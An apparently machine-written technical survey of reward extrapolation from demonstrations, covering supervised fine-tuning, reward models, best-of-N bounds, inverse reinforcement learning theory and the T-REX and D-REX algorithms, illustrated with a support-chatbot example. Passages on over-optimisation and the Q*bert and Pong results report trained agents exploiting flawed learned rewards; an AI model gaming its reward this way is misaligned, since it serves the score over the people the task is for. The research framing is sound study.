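# Reward extrapolation from demonstrations: training a language model to surpass its demonstrator

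## Demonstrations, reward models and what it means to surpass a demonstrator

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then adjust it for a particular use, often with demonstrations. These are example responses, written by a person or another model, that show the behaviour the developers want. A model that copies demonstrations tends to produce responses about as good as the demonstrator's. Reward extrapolation is an attempt to surpass that quality using the same demonstrations. The developer fits a scoring function, called the reward model, to the demonstrations, then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher than the demonstrations.

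Suppose a broadband company wants a chatbot and has ten thousand answers that one experienced support agent wrote to customers. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) lists dialogues between support agents and customers as a readily available kind of demonstration data. The agent is the demonstrator, $\pi_D$, which is formally a probability distribution over answers $y$ for each customer question $x$, because the agent would not word the same reply identically twice. The language model before any training on these answers is the initial policy, $\pi_0$ ("policy" is the usual term for a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions). The agent is good, but some answers are curt, and a few send the customer to a page that no longer exists. Can the company use these answers to train a chatbot that helps customers better than the agent did?

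### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

Most of the relevant methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Applying them to a language model requires describing writing as a decision problem, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) does. The state is the text so far, beginning with the customer's question, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit.

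If the text so far reads "Please restart your" and the model picks "router", the next state is certain to be "Please restart your router". The effect of a robot's motor command is harder to predict because it depends on friction, load and obstacles. Since the next state of the text is always known, the company can generate as many complete new answers as it can pay for, without involving a customer or agent. But support answers have no built-in score to use as a reward, as games do, so the company has to construct a reward from data.

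### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

The simplest way to use the ten thousand answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which needs no reward. SFT adjusts the model so that, at each position in each answer, it gives more probability to the token that the agent wrote next. Researchers in robotics and autonomous driving call this behaviour cloning. The fine-tuned model is the SFT policy, $\pi_{SFT}$.

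SFT has an exact description in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log p(y)/q(y)]$, a measure in nats of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two coincide. For a model $\pi$ and a question $x$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[\log\pi_D(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}[\log\pi(y|x)]$$

$$\arg\min_\pi\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\|\pi)=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

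The first term on the top line does not depend on $\pi$, so only the second affects the optimization, and splitting it token by token gives the SFT objective. This KL divergence is called the forward KL because the demonstrator is its first argument.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction affects which faults a model learns. Suppose the agent answers 70% of router complaints with a careful list of steps and 30% with a one-line brush-off, and treat each as a single response. A model that only produces the list has an infinite forward KL, because it gives zero probability to something the agent does write. Its reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_D)$, is only $\log(1/0.7)$, about 0.36 nats. Minimising the forward KL is "mass-covering" because the model has to spread its probability over everything the demonstrator does, including the brush-offs. Minimising the reverse KL is "mode-seeking"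 because it penalises answers the demonstrator would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalises a model for dropping some of the demonstrator's habits.

Mode-seeking sounds like a way to shed the agent's faults, but it favours what is common, which need not be what is good. Had the brush-off been the 70% habit, a mode-seeking fit would have leaned towards the brush-off. Reverse KL is also harder to minimise. It requires the probability that the agent would have written some answer the model has just made up, and nobody can compute that for a human being. (One workaround trains a discriminator, a classifier that tells the two sources apart.)

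### Reward models from human comparisons

A reward model $r(x,y)$ takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual way to fit one starts from comparisons: annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores by assuming that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

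where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over all pairs of a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every answer to a question changes nothing. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out, the data do not in general pin down a unique reward. A score of 4 means nothing until some other answer to the same question has a score too.

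Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning on demonstrations gives the model a specific response to learn, while feedback on whole responses, such as comparisons, indicates what a better response looks like and which to avoid. Developers now routinely use both. The September 2026 edition of the book describes post-training as SFT, then tuning on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A program can't easily check whether a reply to an angry customer is polite and correct, so the reward model matters here.

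### Two ways of using a reward model

The company can filter the language model's output instead of training the model further. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the customer gets the one with the highest score. Each reply then takes $N$ times as much compute to generate.

How far does this selection move the chatbot from the model it samples from? Researchers long quoted $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence between the two. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the figure is only an upper bound:

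$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(N)}\|\pi_{ref})\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the model that supplies the samples and $\pi^{(N)}$ is the policy that results from selection. The bound is 1.40 nats for $N=10$ and 2.93 nats for $N=50$, so taking five times as many samples raises it by about 1.5 nats. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large $N$ is, the best selection can do is always return the good output, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every answer is very improbable and $N$ is modest, so that the same answer rarely appears twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different method and also shows that best-of-N raises the average reward.

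Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-N answer beats a single ordinary sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. This is because if you draw $N+1$ answers and set one aside, the chance that it is the best is $1/(N+1)$. The limit is 91% for $N=10$ and 98% for $N=50$. A win here means a higher score from the reward model, and customers may not agree with those scores.

The alternative is to change the language model itself, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, usually $\pi_{SFT}$:

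$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})$$

The number $\beta>0$ sets how much drift costs. This problem has a known solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, substitute $\pi^*$ back in: the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so in practice training only approximates the optimum.

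Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. Under the formula, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=1$, and about 55 times as likely at $\beta=0.25$. Because the formula multiplies existing probabilities, an answer with zero probability under $\pi_{ref}$ still gets zero, and an answer so rare that sampling never finds it is, in practice, also out of reach. Best-of-N has this limit more visibly, since it can only choose among the $N$ answers it has sampled.

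*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment that used both methods, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. It used about 6,000 human demonstrations, and added about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers because training on demonstrations alone "is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance". When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the largest model, the chosen answer beat one produced without selection in 68% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model gave a 58% win rate. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This narrow win depended on thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better, and the broadband company has no such judgements.

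### What counts as surpassing

"Better than the demonstrator" can mean several things, and a method can achieve one of them without the others. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define two precisely. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a policy's output and $J(\tau_i)$ the true quality of demonstration $\tau_i$, with $m$ demonstrations in all. A policy beats the average demonstration if

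$$J(\pi)>\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}J(\tau_i)$$

and it beats the best demonstration if $J(\pi)>\max_i J(\tau_i)$. If the agent's answers would earn marks between 4 and 9 with a mean of 6, a chatbot that reliably earns 7 passes the first test and fails the second. For the agent's employer that might be plenty.

The test against the best demonstration needs care with text. Brown, Goo and Niekum worked with video games and simulated robots, where every demonstration attempts the same task, but each of the agent's answers responds to a different customer. A score of 9 on an easy billing question is not a fair benchmark for a chatbot handling a hard line fault, so a sensible comparison has to use the same question for both. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses a stricter standard, measuring how far a trajectory falls short of being better than a demonstration on every measured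 feature at once. By that standard, a chatbot that is more accurate than the agent but ruder has not surpassed the agent.

A model can sometimes beat its demonstrator's average quality without a reward model. Perfect imitation is not enough, since a perfect copy of $\pi_D$ has exactly that average quality. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that, similarly, a model that exactly reproduces an even mixture of experts never does better than the best of them. But they also show that a model can beat the best expert when sampled at low temperature, which concentrates probability on the likeliest outputs and so cancels scattered mistakes, as a majority vote does. They trained small models on human chess games, and those that saw only players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500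 did not surpass those players, which they attribute to less diverse data.

In the company's case, sampling at low temperature would remove a typo that the agent makes once in fifty answers, but it would not correct a wrong belief that the agent repeats every time, because the mistake would then be the most likely answer.

The remaining sense of surpassing concerns questions that the agent never answered. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "skill generalisation": the test inputs are entirely outside the training data, and the model has to combine facts that no single source contained together. The paper studies this with invented facts, using queries that need two links when no simulated expert knows both. A support chatbot can also surpass its demonstrator in a simpler way. If it can answer in Portuguese and the agent cannot, it does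 better with Portuguese customers because of what $\pi_0$ learned before it was trained on the agent's answers.

### The central difficulty

The company wants answers better than the agent's, but no training example shows what one looks like. Fitting a reward to the demonstrations does not by itself supply that information. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard approach to inferring a reward from behaviour, typically looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears close to optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) call this a critical flaw in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, because a mediocre demonstrator then leads to a mediocre policy. If the agent is habitually curt, a reward that treats the agent's answers as near-perfect will treat curtness as part of a good answer. The reward model's score for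 any answer better than all of the agent's is a guess based on worse answers. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring answers whether or not the scores are right, and if either optimises a wrong score hard enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse (over-optimisation).

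## When demonstrations can reveal a goal better than the behaviour shown

When a support agent sends a customer a dead link, most readers can tell that the agent meant to send a working one. A chatbot that imitates the agent's answers will copy the dead link, but one that pursued the agent's goal could fix it. Reward extrapolation depends on demonstrations being a better guide to the goal than to how to reach it. Much of the theory about when it is reasonable to expect this is older than large language models.

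### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the agent never makes a mistake, the ten thousand answers do not determine a reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every answer earns zero, every policy is optimal, including the agent's and one that prints random letters. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones.

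That rules out the constant reward, but the learned reward can still be wrong in a subtler way. Suppose customers value a complete fix at 10, a partial fix at 6 and an insult at 0, and the agent always provides the complete fix. A learned reward of 10, 0 and 0 fits the agent's behaviour just as well, but it scores a partial fix the same as an insult, so the chatbot has no reason to prefer the partial fix when it cannot find the complete one. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that cases like this exist, and that the tie disappears once the learner knows how the three outcomes rank.

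Rankings can quickly reduce ambiguity about the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. Each random comparison would roughly halve the remaining ambiguity, so seven would remove about 99% of it. But Brown, Goo and Niekum accept that nobody can draw such comparisons in practice.

### Matching a demonstrator and beating one

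Ambiguity does no harm if the company only wants to equal the agent. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$. For a support answer the features might be completeness and politeness. Write $\mu(\pi)$ for the average feature values of a policy's answers, so that the policy's true quality is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the chatbot's averages lie within a distance $\delta$ of the agent's, then

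$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_D)|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_D)\|_2\le\delta$$

for any weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The company never has to learn what the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy on that reward, and repeats until no reward gives the demonstrator a margin above $\delta$. It may never recover the true reward, and it doesn't need to.

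The absolute value in that formula cuts both ways. As Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out, the learner will do almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. Suppose the company can train three policies, with average scores between 0 and 1:

| Policy | Completeness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Thorough chatbot | 0.9 | 0.5 |
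| Warm chatbot | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Careless chatbot | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Feature matching requires a mixture of chatbots that averages 0.6 on both features. Sending 40% of customers to the thorough chatbot, 40% to the warm one and 20% to the careless one matches this exactly. A fifth of customers get careless answers because the mixture has to match the agent's mediocre scores.

Syed and Schapire escape this by assuming that the company knows the sign of each weight. More completeness is never worse, and neither is more politeness, although nobody knows how much each one matters. They then treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that make the policy look worst next to the expert:

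$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\ge 0,\;\sum_i w_i=1}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_D)\big]$$

Used alone, the thorough chatbot would do worse than the agent if customers cared only about politeness, and the warm one would do worse if they cared only about completeness. Using each chatbot half the time gives an average of 0.7 on both features, which beats the agent by 0.1 whatever the weights. Syed and Schapire prove that $v^*$ is never negative, so apart from estimation error, the learner risks nothing by trying to beat the demonstrator rather than match it.

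The gain comes mostly from knowing the sign of each feature's weight, meaning whether the feature is good or bad. Syed and Schapire mention that their method can also represent rewards with unknown signs by listing each feature twice, once negated. But then the opponent can turn any departure from the demonstrator's feature averages into a loss, so the best guaranteed result is to match those averages, as feature matching does.

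The demonstrations contribute little in the example, because the company could discard all the agent's answers, look for the policy with the best worst case, and arrive at the same even split. The answers matter when they show how the agent trades one feature against the other. If the agent averaged 0.8 on completeness and 0.5 on politeness, the best mixture would send seven in eight customers to the thorough chatbot, and the guaranteed gain would fall to 0.05.

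It is easy to state whether each of two hand-picked features should raise or lower the reward. A neural reward model computes thousands of unnamed features, and some obvious ones can do either (a longer answer is better until it becomes tedious). The model has to learn these effects from data, and it will get some of them wrong.

### How far short the demonstrator must fall

Brown, Goo and Niekum work out how much error a learner can afford. Let $\hat R=w\cdot\phi$ be the learned reward, where the features $\phi$ can be as complicated as the internal activations of a neural network and the absolute weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is $R^*=\hat R+\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ is the error on each state. A policy $\hat\pi$ trained on $\hat R$ is certain to beat the average demonstration if

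$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the quality of the best possible policy, $J(\pi^*)$, minus the average quality of the demonstrations, $J(\mathcal D)$. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature total between the trained policy and the best one, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the reward model scores a whole answer once, the answer is a single action, $\gamma$ is 0, and the last term is twice the largest error.

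The right-hand side limits how far the trained policy can trail the best one. The trained policy trails by at most $\epsilon_\Phi$ on the features that the learned reward measures. Errors in the learned reward can widen the gap both by undervaluing the best policy's answers and by overvaluing the trained policy's, which explains the factor of 2. If the demonstrator trails the best policy by more than the sum, the trained policy must outperform the demonstrator.

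If the best possible chatbot would average 9.5 marks out of 10 and the agent averages 6, the shortfall is 3.5. If the reward model is never wrong by more than 1 mark and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the chatbot will average at least 7 and beat the agent. For an agent who averages 8, the shortfall is only 1.5, so the reward model's largest error has to stay below 0.5 marks. For an agent who averages 9, even a perfect reward model would not be enough, because the 0.5 lost to imperfect training equals the shortfall. A near-optimal demonstrator is hard to beat because ordinary errors can be as large as the remaining room for improvement.

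The condition is also demanding because $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any possible answer, including answers nobody has written. If the reward model overrates a single polite but nonsensical answer by 3 marks, the right-hand side rises to 6.5, and the guarantee no longer holds even for the agent who averages 6. Errors also accumulate when rewards arrive token by token. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.01 per token adds 2 to the right-hand side.

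A chatbot that fails the condition may still surpass its demonstrator, since the bound covers the worst case and a typical case may be much better. The company also can't check whether the chatbot meets the condition, because both sides of it depend on the true reward. The theorem is more useful as a guide to where effort should go. When the demonstrator is weak, surpassing it depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the learned reward.

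### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, a reward inferred from flawed behaviour alone can be arbitrarily wrong. They describe a person as a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

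For any policy and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that policy. The support agent's curt answers could come from someone who wants to help but is rushed, someone perfectly rational who values brevity above everything, or someone who wants to annoy customers but is bad at it. Chatbots that competently pursued these goals would behave very differently, but more answers from the same agent wouldn't show which goal the agent has, because all three pairings of planner and reward predict the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner then adopts, some reward makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

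Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward. One such pair is a planner that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else. This pair is barely longer than a description of the behaviour, so it is close to the simplest possible, and it treats every dead link as intended. A sensible pair has to describe the agent's aims and biases separately, which takes a longer program. Any sensible pair also has a reversed version of about the same length, in which the agent wants the opposite and acts against what it wants. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition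 of a reasonable language.

Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation, working out what the person wants would still be an open problem. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but here "a perfectly accurate model will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Improving on the human requires a model of the human's mistakes, which determines which parts of the behaviour to discard.

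Christiano himself replies that inferring goals works well enough in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city. Replying to a customer about a router looks closer to driving, but replying to a grieving customer who wants to close a dead parent's account may not be.

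Other researchers model mistakes in more detail. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. Their system can infer goals from suboptimal sequences of actions, to the extent that real people fail in the way the model assumes. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, survey results on the effects of wrong assumptions about behaviour. These include a proof by Hong and colleagues (2023) that in some settings with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

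Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning the connection between behaviour and reward from data. They collect behaviour on tasks whose true rewards they know, and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The network came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. The method requires new demonstrators to err in the same way as those in the training data. The broadband company would also need many example answers whose rewards it already knew, and if it had those it could train a reward model on them directly.

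The main point still holds, because each of these replies adds an assumption about how people err. The assumption can be modest. D-REX, an algorithm that Brown, Goo and Niekum propose, assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise to a copy of the demonstrator makes it worse. This excludes the agent who secretly wants to annoy customers but not the agent who loves brevity, since noise would also disrupt the curtness.

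### What a reward can add to supervised fine-tuning

Even with a sound assumption about mistakes, it is unclear what training a reward model could achieve that SFT could not. The reward model and the SFT policy learn from the same ten thousand answers. Passing that data through a reward model cannot add information to it, and neither can sampling new answers from the language model.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model first does not improve the final policy. The paper mostly studies human comparisons. A developer can fit a reward model to these and then run reinforcement learning, or train the language model on the comparisons directly, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of functions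 and both optimisations are perfect.

They have a matching result for demonstrations. It concerns a variant of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method that raises the probability of the demonstrations and lowers the probability of the model's own samples. In the simplest version, with a linear loss, the second half does nothing on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)=\nabla 1=0$$

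A model's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all its samples down equally has no net effect and leaves only the SFT update.

Results in practice differ from the theory, and Swamy and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out why. They trained Pythia language models (2023) to summarise posts, using comparisons between summaries. Both routes began from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons and optimiser. For the indirect route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the model was then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

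The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simpler function takes fewer examples to learn, so the reward model gets close to the correct function, while the language model, which has to learn the harder skill directly, does not. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Supporting this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model. Nearly tripling the number of posts the language model practised on barely helped, which counts against the idea that the benefit comes from extra practice.

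The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear where judging is as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the indirect route gained about 1 percentage point at most. It gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human reference summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Both results fit the prediction, but each test also changes something else. Two-word summaries may leave any method less room to improve, and a reward model can hardly learn ROUGE-L for posts whose references it has never seen.

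Swamy and colleagues argue that their reasoning extends to demonstrations, and they cite other work with similar results, but their own experiments use only comparisons. Each comparison includes an answer that was judged worse. The broadband company has only the agent's answers, so it must find something worse to compare them with.

If the argument carries over, it suggests how a reward could improve on the agent as well as imitate the agent more efficiently. "Lists the steps in order and links to a working page" is a short rule, while a full description of which dead links the agent uses, and when, is much longer. A reward model that learns the short rule first will leave out many of the mistakes. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the developer has already fixed the planner by assuming that the agent aims at the reward and only sometimes misses, so simplicity is needed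 only to select the reward. But some faults also follow short rules, such as "Shorter is better", which a reward model will readily learn from a curt agent.

### Averaging out mistakes

A model can also avoid copying complicated mistakes without using a reward. Zhang and colleagues, whose chess models outplayed the players they learned from, prove that sampling at low temperature can do this when a single expert is right except for occasional random answers, or when several experts are each reliable on a different part of the task.

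Suppose the company has two agents and every problem has five possible fixes. One agent always knows the right fix for a router and guesses at random about bills. The other always knows the right fix for a bill and guesses about routers. Half the questions are of each kind, so each agent is right 60% of the time. A model that copies their pooled answers gives the right fix a probability of 0.6 and each wrong one 0.1, so it is no more accurate than either agent. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. At $\tau=0.5$, the right fix has a weight of 0.36 and the four wrong ones 0.01 each, so the model is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. But low temperature also amplifies false beliefs that the agents share. If both agents gave the same wrong fix 60% of the time, the model would give it 90% of the time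 at $\tau=0.5$.

In the chess experiments, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the top-ranked move of Stockfish, a strong chess program, 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% of the time near temperature zero. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average. The improvement was concentrated in a small number of positions, and exceeded 5 points in some of them. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder differently.

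This would also explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Consistent with this, they found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose. A 1500-rated player presumably lacks knowledge that other 1500-rated players also lack, so averaging their moves cannot supply it.

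Averaging therefore relies on the right answer being more common than any particular wrong one. Inverse reinforcement learning often relies on a similar assumption. A standard model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, treats people as choosing better actions more often than worse ones. According to a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate (2022) that Schwarzer and colleagues report, this model leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. A reward model that relies on Boltzmann rationality will go wrong on the same shared beliefs that cause low-temperature sampling to fail. A reward might do more on answers that no demonstrator gave. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

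## Learning from ranked or deliberately degraded demonstrations

Suppose the support agent's supervisor ranks twelve of the agent's replies to the same complaint from worst to best. None is ideal, but the better ones list more of the necessary steps and contain fewer dead links. The replies alone wouldn't show whether the reward should rise or fall with either feature, but a reward that reproduces the ranking has to add points for steps and subtract them for dead links. It will then score a reply with every necessary step and no dead links above the best of the twelve, even though nobody has written such a reply.

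Brown and colleagues built the Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) algorithm on this idea in 2019. It fits a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, which a constant reward cannot do.

### T-REX: fitting a reward to a ranking

T-REX starts from demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$, ordered from worst to best. Each is a recording of one attempt at a task, such as the video frames of one game, and it need not include the player's button presses. A neural network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ scores each state $s$, and the sum over a recording, $\hat J(\tau)$, is its predicted quality. Training minimises

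$$-\sum_{\tau_i\prec\tau_j}\log\sigma\big(\hat J(\tau_j)-\hat J(\tau_i)\big)$$

where $\tau_i\prec\tau_j$ means that $\tau_j$ ranks higher. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the total for a recording in place of the score for an answer.

Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations for each Atari game, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training data, they cut a random snippet from each recording in a pair and labelled the one from the better recording as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because weak players have good moments, but the method produced 6,000 pairs for most games. They also required the better recording's snippet to start no earlier than the other. Otherwise, the network would sometimes be trained to score the opening of a good game above the end of a poor one, which would penalise progress. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to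 train a new player to maximise the learned reward.

Brown and colleagues used programs as demonstrators. They trained a player on the true game score, saved copies while it was still weak, and ranked recordings of the copies' play by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not simply read them. In a second experiment, online workers watched the same recordings in pairs and chose the better one, so the ranking included human mistakes. The last column gives the share of pairs on which the workers' majority choice agreed with the true score.

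| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Accuracy of human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

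With the true ranking of demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. However, each result is the best of three training runs, and choosing the best run requires the true score, which a developer who needed T-REX would not have.

The Q*bert score, forty times the best demonstration's, is poor evidence that the reward extrapolated well, because the learned reward predicted true scores badly in that game. The trained player had learned to earn points repeatedly by getting an enemy to jump off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. In the other games except Hero, where T-REX never scored a point, the reward tracked the true score well beyond the demonstrations.

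T-REX failed on Hero, a game in which the player must find a way through a maze while rescuing people and destroying enemies. When Brown and colleagues gave it recordings of novice human players, it also failed on two similar games, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, but it beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. A single ranking may not be enough to show how several objectives trade off.

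To test how accurate the ranking has to be, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbours in the true ranking of demonstrations for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The human rankings were mostly less accurate than that, yet T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. T-REX scored almost nothing on Enduro, which had the least accurate ranking, but did very well on Beam Rider, whose ranking was only slightly better.

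Results with simulated robots, whose task was to move forward as fast as possible, show what kind of improvement T-REX finds. In the HalfCheetah task, the best of the nine weakest demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and the policy trained with T-REX covered 46.9. It moved with the same crawling gait as the demonstrations, only faster. Given better demonstrations, which reached 89.9, T-REX produced an upright gait that reached 143.4. Training on the true reward reached 199. With a four-legged robot called Ant, though, the best demonstration covered 54.6 and T-REX only 7.3. (All the robots also received a hand-written penalty for effort, so the demonstrations were not the only source of the reward.)

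In the robot experiments, Brown and colleagues also ranked the recordings without anyone having to judge them, by sorting them by when the learning program had produced them. This assumes the program improved with practice, and it gave similar results on most tasks. The broadband company could try this if it had the agent's answers from the first week onwards. But its agent was already experienced, so the later answers may be no better than the earlier ones.

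### D-REX: making worse demonstrations on purpose

Later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum removed the need for a supplied ranking with Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which creates bad demonstrations itself. It trains a copy of the demonstrator by behaviour cloning, then runs the copy many times at several noise levels $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of replacing each action with a random one. It ranks every recording with less noise above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

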